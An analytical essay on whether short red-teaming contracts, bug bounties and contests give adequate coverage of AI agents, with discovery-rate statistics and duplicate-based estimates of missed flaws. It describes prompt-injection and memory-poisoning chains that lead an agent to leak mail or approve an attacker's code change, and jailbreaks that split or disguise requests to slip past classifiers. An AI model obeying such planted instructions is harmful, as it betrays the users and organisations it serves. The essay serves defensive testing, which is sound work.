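# Whether short-term contracted red teaming gives adequate adversarial coverage of AI agents

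## What do short engagements test, and what counts as adequate coverage?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, a browser or a code terminal, to act over several steps. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures before real attackers do. Companies that build or deploy agents often hire outsiders to do this through contracts for hours or weeks of work, bounties for each flaw found, or contests with prizes. These short engagements, meaning outside tests with a fixed end, can only sample what might go wrong. Whether the sample is good enough depends first on how much there is to attack.

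### Where an agent is open to attack

The obvious way to attack a chatbot is through the text a user types. An agent also reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because the model receives its owner's instructions and the outside material as a single input. The agent's tools can change things in the world, and the data they return may also carry instructions. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, an attacker's text can reappear weeks later. The agent also holds permissions and may take messages from other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts most of this into four layers (inputs, tools, memory and other agents), and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds the supply chain of models, plugins and data.

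Real incidents have already occurred through most of these routes. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from the software-security community OWASP, cites incidents for six of its ten kinds of failure, including hidden prompts that made office assistants leak data and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. It cites none for messages between agents. Research is similarly uneven. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 56.8% of the attacks reach the agent through the conversation itself, and only five papers deal with communication between agents.

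*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the attack surface grows with the product of these additions rather than their sum. An agent with three sources of outside text and four tools has seven components but twelve routes from a source to a tool. Adding a memory that can carry an instruction into a later session doubles the routes to twenty-four. Many of these routes will be harmless, but a tester with a few days has to choose which ones to test.

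### What red teaming brought with it from security

The term "red teaming" passed from the military to computer security and then to AI. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, traced this history in a 2025 article that drew on a workshop of academics, officials and companies. American war games pitted a "blue team" against an enemy "red team". In cybersecurity, the red team became a group of skilled intruders who try to get into a particular building or network, and it is usually clear whether they got in. AI developers use the term more loosely, for testers who repeatedly prompt a model to try to get output that its maker does not want. The workshop's participants acknowledged that AI red teaming had no agreed best practices and that even what it means to "break" a model was an open question. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) had already found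 that exercises under this name differed in purpose, target, setting and consequences, and warned that treating them as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater".

As in security testing, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. Yet CSET observed that people often hear "we will red-team this model" as an assurance that the model will be safe. Other limits are more specific to AI. Most exercises test a model in isolation because testers' time is scarce, so they miss problems that arise between the model and the services around it. The results also describe a single moment, and may change if the model, its guardrails or the team of testers changes. For agents, the most important limit is that the model is tested in isolation, because an agent is a system of many parts, like the networks that security red teams have always tested.

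### Four arrangements

Companies organise this work in four main ways, three of them short.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | How long it runs | What testers can reach | How they earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted engagement | Named testers from a hired firm | Hours to a few weeks | Whatever the contract grants, from a chat window to source code | A fee for agreed work |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | The offer may stay open for years; each hunter decides how long to stay | Usually the public product | A reward per valid flaw, usually for the first report only |
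| Red-teaming competition | Anyone who signs up, or a vetted group | Usually days to weeks | Set scenarios in a simulated environment | Prizes |
| Standing internal team | Employees | Without a fixed end | Potentially code, logs and unreleased models | A salary |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model) gives unusually concrete figures for contracted work. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and another, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts. Both tested whether users could misuse the model for cyberattacks, not whether outsiders could hijack an agent, so the figures show the size of such a job but aren't evidence about hijacking.

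Bounties vary more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical flaws in its software, and sets aside bonus pools for short campaigns on newly launched features. OpenAI runs a separate programme for safety flaws in its agents, and Quinn reported for the news site Digit that it opened with a top reward of $7,500. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened a contest in indirect prompt injection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without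 guardrails.

Outside red teamers usually work on short engagements, but they can also work continuously. OpenAI has engineers who use its own models to find flaws and test fixes, which is continuing internal work. It has also hired an outside firm, SpecterOps, for what Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, describes as "continuous adversarial red teaming" of its corporate and production systems.

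A purchased test can be very small. Toloka's *We red-teamed an AI agent in 4 hours*, an advertisement for the company's own service, describes a test of an office assistant with document search, email and support tickets. Testers worked through eight categories, made up of four kinds of data to extract and four techniques such as impersonation, and made at least three attempts in each. The job took about four hours and cost $720; a test of only two categories costs about $180. The "302 security specialists" in the headline is the number who matched the buyer's filters, not the number who attacked the agent. In the published example, the agent refused a request for personnel information but named the file it was protecting. A tester who claimed authority then got it to "verify" what the file contained.

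That is a real finding at low cost. But Toloka's testers use the same web address as any user and have no access to the backend. They cannot directly see what the agent has stored, and they cannot plant a document for it to find unless the page accepts uploads.

### One agent, two failures

Suppose a company gives its staff an office agent that can read and send email, manage the calendar, change and run code in the company's repository, and save notes to a memory it consults in later sessions.

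A shallow failure is one that a single input at one point of the system can trigger. For example, an outsider sends an email with a hidden line of text that causes an agent tidying the inbox to file an invoice in the wrong folder. A tester with a mailbox can try this in a minute and see immediately whether it worked. Shallow failures can still be harmful. In Anthropic's illustration of prompt injection, hidden text in an email makes the agent forward a month of internal messages to the attacker.

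Suppose instead that the outsider gets a document into a shared folder. The agent summarises it for a junior employee and saves a false rule about a supplier to its memory, with no visible effect. Some weeks later, a senior engineer who may approve code changes asks the agent to prepare a release that involves this supplier. The agent recalls the rule and, acting with the engineer's permissions, lets through a change that the outsider could not have made. Security people call such a program a "confused deputy" because someone who lacks authority gets it to use the authority it has. This is a chained failure, meaning that it needs several dependent steps, and it would not occur without the document, the saved memory, the engineer's permissions and the later request.

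The office agent is invented, but researchers treat the individual links in its failure as real risks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) considers an attacker with no special privileges whose planted entries later mislead a different user, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes MINJA, an attack that poisons shared memory using only ordinary queries. On permissions, *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that the infrastructure works as designed and attributes the risk to agents that have more authority than their tasks need. So a tester who checks the mail server, the memory store and the repository separately may find no bug in any of them. To observe the chained failure, a tester needs a way to plant the document, two accounts with different rights, a memory that persists between sessions, and either weeks to wait or a way to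 make the trigger occur sooner.

### Three meanings of coverage

Ideally, coverage would be the number of failures that testing has found divided by the number that a capable attacker could find. Nobody knows the second number, so testers and vendors report substitutes, and "coverage" can refer to at least three of them.

Component coverage is the share of the system's parts that testers tried. The office agent's parts are email, calendar, code, memory and permissions. One crude injection through each would give full component coverage without testing for the chained failure, which arises from the connections between parts. Failure-type coverage is the share of known kinds of failure that testers tried. Toloka's eight categories are a claim to this kind of coverage, and so is any test plan that follows the OWASP list. Failure-type coverage depends on the list used, so a kind of failure that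 nobody has written down counts as neither covered nor missed.

Attacker coverage concerns how strong an adversary the testers imitated, which alone can change the result. For Anthropic, Gray Swan ran two versions of its automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios. The later, stronger version had trained for longer on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5, in its extended-thinking mode and without extra safeguards, the weaker attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 9.26% and 56.87%. Opus 5 therefore looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Both attackers had trained on the test scenarios, so the absolute rates are probably higher than an attacker new to those scenarios would achieve. Even so, the reversal shows that testing with a single mediocre attacker can mislead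 anyone choosing a model or signing off an agent.

A vendor can be thorough in one of these senses while neglecting the others. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP's guide for buyers of AI red teaming lists vague promises of "complete coverage" as a warning sign and calls for testing of advanced agents that carries state from one session to the next.

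### Adequate against whom, and for what

Coverage is adequate if the likely attacker would probably not find the failures the red team missed, or could do little with them. Another article from CSET, on the design of red-teaming exercises, gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears a smooth talker. If a team with lockpicks fails to get in, the bank learns very little about whether a smooth talker could. A threat model settles such choices by describing the attacker, the system and the harm, and without one a claim of adequacy has no definite meaning. Practitioners seem to agree. Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 of them for *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, and the interviewees considered the threat model one of four things essential to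 report.

Whether coverage is adequate depends as much on the harm an agent could do as on the attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five hijacking tasks on an agent built on a 2024 model, and the average success rate was 57%. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* points out that this average combines tasks as different as sending an innocuous email to a stranger and stealing a user's files, then sending a ransom note. Four hours of testing through a chat window might well be enough if the office agent could do nothing worse than misfile messages, but it is hard to see how that would be enough for an agent with access to the code repository.

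It is less clear how many attempts the likely attacker gets. Anthropic argues that its automated tests deliberately favor the attacker, since real attackers do not know the target deployment and risk detection with each attempt. That is fair for an attack on one company, but Anthropic also notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. On a benchmark of injection attacks from earlier competitions, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would hijack about one agent.

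### When "found" and "fixed" are matters of degree

An ordinary software bug usually appears every time someone supplies the input that causes it, so a developer can check a fix by running that input again. A language model may respond differently to the same input each time, so an attack can fail on one try and succeed on another. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, almost all would have succeeded within 25 tries, so some attacks evidently kept failing. Repetition reveals weaknesses that appear only occasionally, but it doesn't help an attack that the model reliably resists.

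Small tests often miss attacks that work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 10%, three tries reveal the attack only 27% of the time. Small retests are also weak evidence that a patch worked. If the attack fails three times in a row after a patch, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 200 failures in a row, that upper limit falls to about 1.5%.

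The system also changes between tests. Some requests to Fable 5.1 trigger a safety filter, which passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests were passed to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. A company could therefore truthfully report that its new model no longer had the weakness while users of the product were still exposed to it.

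In 2023 OpenAI excluded model-safety problems from its bug bounty because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The safety bounty it opened in 2026 does accept hijacked agents, if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This threshold lets staff confirm and pay for behaviour that doesn't occur every time, but it excludes an attack that works one time in five. An attacker with twenty tries would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once with such an attack.

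## How fast do new findings run out?

Testers on a short engagement look for many failures at once and tend to find the easy ones first. A discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct failures found against the hours spent or the number of testers, often rises steeply and then flattens. The flat part may mean that few failures are left, but it can also mean that the remaining ones are much harder to find.

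Suppose an agent has twenty failures. Ten have a 10% chance each of turning up in any given hour of testing, and the other ten have a 0.1% chance each. After 40 hours, testers would, on average, have found almost all of the easy failures and 0.4 hard ones. Another 40 hours would add only about half a finding. New findings would then be rare, even though about nine of the twenty failures would still be undiscovered.

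Testers may also become less likely to find a failure as testing goes on, perhaps because they have used up their best ideas. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a bound for this case. Let *q*ₜ be the minimum chance that testers find and fix a particular failure in round *t*, given everything that happened before. The chance that the failure survives *n* rounds is then at most (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ). This product shrinks to zero if the *q*s add up to infinity, so testers can be certain to find the failure eventually even if their chance of finding it falls each round. But that may take more rounds than anyone would pay for. If the chance is 10% in the first round, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, testers have a 35% chance of finding the failure within 40 rounds and only a 53% chance within a thousand.

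In some tests, the rate of new findings barely slows before testing stops. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that look for security holes in software, tracked three runs of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on each target. Genuine findings grew roughly linearly on average, though in one run they levelled off while false alarms kept increasing. Successful attacks also grew almost linearly in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest to attack AI agents. When growth is still linear as the money runs out, there is no way to tell from the curve where it would have levelled off.

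The total number of flaws may not be fixed. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), which reviews this question for ordinary software, concludes that discovery slows down in mature code but new code keeps adding flaws. The owner of an AI agent can also add flaws by connecting a new tool or replacing the model.

### What bug bounties show

The most detailed measurements come from ordinary software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) used the dates of rewards disclosed up to February 2016 to study 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations. In most programmes, findings peaked within weeks of the launch. Rediscoveries of browser bugs also cluster early, as expected if many people start with the same easy flaws. Across all 35 programmes, the typical rate then fell in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t*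 is the time since launch. On that curve, the tenth week yields 40% as many findings as the first. Exceptions included Twitter's programme, where the rate was almost constant, and the one run by the social network VKontakte, where findings peaked months after launch.

For any one researcher, the fall was much steeper. The frequency with which a researcher found a *k*-th bug in the same programme fell as *k*^−1.85, so a second bug was about 28% as common as a first and a tenth about 1.4% as common. A researcher's cumulative reward grew only as *k*^1.40. Maillart and colleagues multiplied this frequency by the cumulative reward to get an expected payoff, which fell as *k*^−0.45. When they counted a researcher's finds across all programmes, the frequency fell only as *k*^−1.05 and the expected payoff rose slightly. Researchers therefore had a higher expected payoff from moving to another programme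 than from continuing to search the same one.

Researchers could move to newly opened programmes. In the study's basic regression, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. The effect was weaker for the oldest programmes, which the authors had expected to lose the most.

Bringing in more people worked better than waiting for the same people to find more. The number of bugs found in a programme grew as *h*^1.10, where *h* is the number of researchers, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each person has particular skills and habits of mind, finds the bugs that these reveal, and then stops finding new ones. This is a good argument for rotating testers. The exponent is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned researchers to programmes at random,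 and a big product with many bugs probably attracts more researchers.

It is also unclear how well the individual curve applies to contracted work. The data record rewards but not hours, so a researcher who left after finding two bugs looks the same as one who kept searching for another month and found nothing more. A contracted tester paid by the hour has less reason to leave, so their rate of findings may fall less sharply than the bounty figures suggest. But a contract often supplies only a few testers, and a small group can run out of ideas.

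One way to keep people searching is to raise the reward over time. Maillart and colleagues describe an auction that Andy Ozment, a researcher in the economics of security, proposed in 2004. The reward at time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ + *εt*,

where *R*₀ is the starting reward and *ε* is the amount by which it rises in each unit of time. If the reward starts at $1,000 and rises by $100 a week, a bug reported after ten weeks earns $2,000. The increase compensates researchers for the growing difficulty of finding each new bug. Since only the first person to report a bug gets paid, anyone who holds one back to wait for a higher price risks losing everything. The hard part is choosing *R*₀ and *ε* without knowing how much work the next bug will take or how many people are looking for it. The HackerOne figures suggest that the increase might have to be large. If the chance of a find kept falling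 as *k*^−1.85, a researcher's cumulative reward would have to grow as *k*^1.85 just to hold the expected payoff steady.

### The arithmetic of chains

The hard failures in the example of twenty had a 0.1% chance of turning up in any given hour. A chained failure can easily be that hard to find, even if no single step is. Suppose that each step works on 10% of tries and a tester has 40 tries.

If the failure needs only one step, the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.9^40, or 98.5%, by the earlier formula for repeated tries.

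If three steps must all succeed in the same try to produce the failure, each try has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance of finding the failure in 40 tries is 1 − 0.999^40, or 3.9%.

Now suppose that the tester can see when a step has worked and can start the next try from there. Three successes anywhere in the 40 tries are enough, so the tester misses the failure only with zero, one or two successes. The chances of these are

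0.9^40 + 40 × 0.1 × 0.9^39 + 780 × 0.1² × 0.9^38 = 0.015 + 0.066 + 0.142 = 0.223,

where 780 is the number of ways to pick two tries out of 40. The chance of completing the chain is therefore about 78%.

| Tries | One step | Three steps, all in the same try | Three steps, each seen and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% | 7% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 3.9% | 78% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 7.7% | 99% |

Doubling the tester's tries from 40 to 80 raises the chance of finding the chain from 3.9% to 7.7%. Letting the tester see and keep each step raises it to 78% with only 40 tries. Without that help, the tester would need about 1,500 tries to reach 78%.

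For the office agent described earlier, a tester can see a step if they can read the agent's memory and check immediately whether it contains the false rule about the supplier. They can keep a step if they have a saved copy of the agent in that state, which lets them vary the later request for a release without planting the document again each time. A tester who can do neither sees only that the agent did not let the change through, and can't tell whether the first or the last step failed.

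These figures assume that every try at a step has the same 10% chance, whatever happened before. Real testers learn from their failures, which should improve their odds. But some approaches may keep failing, as in CAISI's repeated attacks. If "10%" means that one approach in ten always works and the other nine never do, a tester who repeats a single approach 40 times has a 10% chance of success, not 98.5%.

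Progress can also come in jumps. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes how an AI system that can recognise a bug may still fail in many runs, until it happens to have the right files and assumptions together. It also warns that finding a bug is much easier once someone has pointed to the right part of the code. Similarly, testers with access to an agent's memory are more likely to find a chain, but the time they take will understate how long an outsider would need.

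### Two tests of a chat model's safeguard

Two tests that Anthropic ran around the start of 2025, on a chat model rather than an agent, show that similar amounts of work can produce different results. A jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards through prompting, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic's safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, uses separate AI models to screen the user's messages and the chat model's answers. These models learn from examples that another model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

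*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test, a two-month closed bounty on HackerOne. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

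In nine reports, participants still got answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Another report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug that let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) through after the safeguard had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but a company paying for a test of its whole product would want to know about it. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

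Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the second test, a public demonstration that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. In it, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody succeeded on all eight. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Testers whose contract ended on the fifth day would have reported that the safeguard held.

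The public crowd and the invited experts probably attacked quite different systems, so their results don't show that a crowd is simply better. The prototype in the closed bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product but presumably harder to break. By February Anthropic had an updated version, trained on chemical weapons in particular, that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The demonstration's questions suggest that it used something close to this version.

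The participants also got different feedback. For most of the closed bounty, they could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. In the demonstration, an automated grader judged their answers level by level as they worked. Anthropic acknowledges that this was a tighter feedback loop than a real attacker would have, since someone who wanted to make a weapon could check an answer only by following it. The demonstration therefore gave participants much of the visible progress that matters so much in the arithmetic above. Nobody can say how much of the result was due to the feedback and how much to a weaker safeguard.

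Sharma and colleagues also made a chain calculation, from the defender's side. They imagined a weapons project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. Each step has a 95% chance of success with an unguarded model, and an average chance of 77% with the safeguard and a user as good as their best red teamer. Over 50 steps, that difference cuts the chance of completing the project by a factor of about 100,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that real users could recover from some mistakes by asking again. This matters because a user who can tell that a step has failed and repeat it is in the same position as the tester who keeps each success.

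### What newer versions have shown

Further testing revealed a systematic weakness in the original design, which examined the user's input and the model's output separately. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had seen the question would understand it. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the input and output together, and later reduced the computation it needed by using a simpler check to select which exchanges to examine closely.

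*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions by the number of high-risk findings. A finding is high-risk if the attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Queries by red teamers | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
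|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Both sides read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None |
| Final production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

The first row is striking compared with the closed bounty, where thousands of hours had produced no universal jailbreak. But the system in the first row was again a different build, with smaller classifiers and far fewer refusals.

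The final version underwent an estimated 1,736 hours of attack and had the lowest rate of findings of the four, but the counts are too small to establish how much better it is. If it were as easy to break as the version in the first row, there would still be about a 15% chance of one high-risk finding or none, assuming that findings are independent. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce only about one universal jailbreak on average, so finding none is weak evidence of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also raised the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions during the testing, which makes the rows harder to compare.

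The bounty on the two-stage version took in 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty's count stayed at zero because of who took part and the methods they used.

Anthropic has since used classifiers against cyberattacks as well. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards so far, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government knew by 12 June of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed these safeguards. The narrow bypass got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Weaker models could do this too.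 Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and as of 30 June it knew of no universal jailbreak for the model.

Anthropic then opened a HackerOne programme for further reports and published a draft scale for rating their severity. The scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that combines with other open findings into something materially worse. An outside tester who knows only their own findings cannot spot such a combination.

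## What do duplicate findings say about what was missed?

When several people attack the same agent, some will report the same failure, and every report after the first is a duplicate. Duplicates give some idea of how many failures remain, though companies mostly see them as waste. If testers keep reporting failures that others have already found, there may be few left to find, or at least few that similar testers can find.

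### What duplicates cost

Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* that several researchers may each spend weeks on the same bug, although a bounty pays only the first to report it.

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 hunters to list what affected their choice of programmes and their experience of bounties. Another 159 hunters rated the 54 resulting factors, and the researchers interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons. Only four of the first 56 mentioned duplicates unprompted, but the second group's ratings put duplicates among the top five of 16 challenges. The researchers converted these ratings into a worth *π* for each challenge, where the probability that a hunter rates challenge *j* above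 challenge *k* is *π*ⱼ/(*π*ⱼ + *π*ₖ). Slow or missing replies, the top challenge, had a worth of 0.130 and duplicates had 0.078, so a hunter would rate poor replies the bigger problem about 63% of the time.

Six interviewees blamed duplicates on companies that take too long to patch, because others can keep finding a flaw until it is fixed. Three said duplicates mainly affect hunters who look for easy bugs. Four wanted the company to add them to the original report, even without payment, to assure them that the earlier report existed. Each interviewee discussed only some of the factors, so these counts don't show how common the opinions are.

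The burden on the company is triage, the work of sorting reports. Bugcrowd's *State of Bug Bounty Report* (2015) covers 37,227 submissions to its bounty platform over two and a half years. Of these, 7,958 contained valid vulnerabilities and 3,621 earned a reward, so someone had to read about ten submissions for each one rewarded.

The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that roughly 40% of submissions to Bugcrowd's public programmes were duplicates and another 35% were invalid. A duplicate describes a real flaw that the company already knows about. Invalid reports take up time but don't help estimate how many flaws remain, because they describe no flaw that the programme recognises.

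AI has made invalid reports a much bigger problem. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the bug bounty for its open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, runs a separate bounty for its AI products, and expects to give an update in the first quarter of 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google complained about invalid reports rather than duplicates, but many hunters running similar models on the same code may well produce more of both.

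Contracted testers are paid even when they duplicate each other's work, so duplication wastes the buyer's money. Testers can avoid it by dividing up the system. Cuevas and colleagues held focus groups with the top five of 18,201 teams in a two-week hacking contest and found that these teams assigned tasks by speciality, which reduced duplicated work. But if testers never overlap, their findings give the buyer no evidence about what they all missed. As a compromise, two groups could work separately for the first few days and then pool their findings.

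### How often people find the same flaw

Studies of ordinary software report very different rates of duplicate discovery. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers the bounty programs for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in those two browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses a private stock of more than 200 exploits, or programs that take advantage of a flaw, to check how often outsiders found and disclosed the same flaws.

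| Source | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finifter and colleagues, as cited by Herr and colleagues | Rediscovery of flaws in Chrome | 4.6% |
| Herr and colleagues | Flaws that at least two parties reported | 12.7% overall (3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android) |
| Ablon and Bogart | Flaws in the private stock that outsiders disclosed | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
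| Cuevas and colleagues, citing earlier work | Duplicates among all submissions to bounties | 30–40% |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. If a program has ten known flaws, nine reported by one person each and one reported by eleven people, Herr and colleagues would give a rediscovery rate of 10%, because one flaw in ten has a duplicate. A bounty platform would give a rate of 50%, because ten of the 20 reports are duplicates.

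The rediscovery rate also varies with severity. In data that Bugcrowd supplied to Herr and colleagues, it was 16.9% for the most severe flaws, and 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two of Bugcrowd's five severity levels. A rate based only on serious flaws will therefore tend to be lower than one based on everything that hunters submit.

Record-keeping can make a rediscovery rate too high or too low. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues counted a Chrome flaw as rediscovered if its record in the bug database had been merged with another. A blog post, *Something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), objected that merged records do not show that two people found the flaw independently. The researchers checked and found that many of the duplicates came from Google's automated testing tools, and that others were repeat reports by the same person. The rates for Chrome and Firefox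 each fell by about three percentage points. Records can also miss a rediscovery. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them.

Ablon and Bogart's rates are low partly because they compare two different groups, the makers of private exploits and the people who publish flaws. The researchers suggest that these groups look for different flaws and use different techniques. This may be the more relevant comparison for a company that buys short tests, since it wants to know whether its testers will find what a capable attacker has found. In a typical 90-day period, all the public work on the affected software exposed less than 1% of the private stock. But the data end in March 2016, so they predate the AI systems that now search code for flaws, and none of them concern AI agents.

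### From overlap to an estimate

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see. Three of their methods carry over to red teaming.

The simplest uses two teams that work separately. Say that one finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the failures in the system, then its 15 findings imply a total of 60:

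*N* ≈ (20 × 15) / 5 = 60.

The two teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different failures between them, so about 30 remain unfound.

With such small numbers, luck has a large effect on the estimate. If there really were 60 failures and each team was equally likely to find any one of them, an overlap of three or seven would not be unusual. An overlap of three would give an estimate of 100 failures, with 68 unfound, while seven would give 43, with 15 unfound. If the lists did not overlap, the formula would give no estimate.

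The second method, Good–Turing estimation, takes its name from the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next report will describe something new. Suppose that a bounty has received 40 valid reports, duplicates included, and that 12 of them describe issues that nobody else reported. The estimate is

12 / 40 = 30%.

Any one of the 40 reports would be new to someone who had read the other 39 only if its issue appeared in none of them. This is true of 12 of the 40 reports, so the next report should have about a 30% chance of being new, provided that it comes from the same kinds of people working in the same way.

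Good–Turing estimates don't indicate how many issues remain. A 30% chance of something new could come from a few issues that are fairly easy to find or from thousands that are each very hard. A third method, Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a rough minimum for the number. If *f*₁ issues have one report each and *f*₂ have exactly two, the number of unseen issues is at least about

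*f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If the 40 reports describe 22 issues, with 12 reported once, six reported twice and four reported four times each, then *f*₁ is 12, *f*₂ is 6, and at least 144/12 = 12 issues remain unseen, for a total of at least 34. The reasoning is that rarely reported issues resemble unreported ones, so if many issues have one report and few have two, many others probably have none.

Software researchers already use this approach. Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist, treats automated testing as a search for species, in which each new kind of program behaviour counts as a species and Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. An automated tester can run millions of inputs, so its counts are far larger than a red team's. For a short engagement on an agent, the methods take almost no extra work, but the vendor has to record how many times testers independently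 found each failure, because a list of distinct findings doesn't include those counts.

### Why the estimates usually come out too low

The two-team method can produce very large errors because it wrongly assumes that all failures are about equally easy to find. In the earlier example, an agent has ten easy failures, each with a 10% chance of being found per hour of testing, and ten hard ones, each with a 0.1% chance. Suppose two teams test this agent separately for 40 hours each.

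Each team finds an easy failure with probability 98.5% and a hard one with probability 3.9%. On average, each team therefore finds 10.2 failures, and the lists share 9.7. The formula gives

(10.2 × 10.2) / 9.7 ≈ 10.8.

The teams have also found about 10.8 of the twenty failures between them, so the method wrongly indicates that none remain. About nine do, and nearly all of them are hard. The large overlap shows only that both teams have found all the easy failures.

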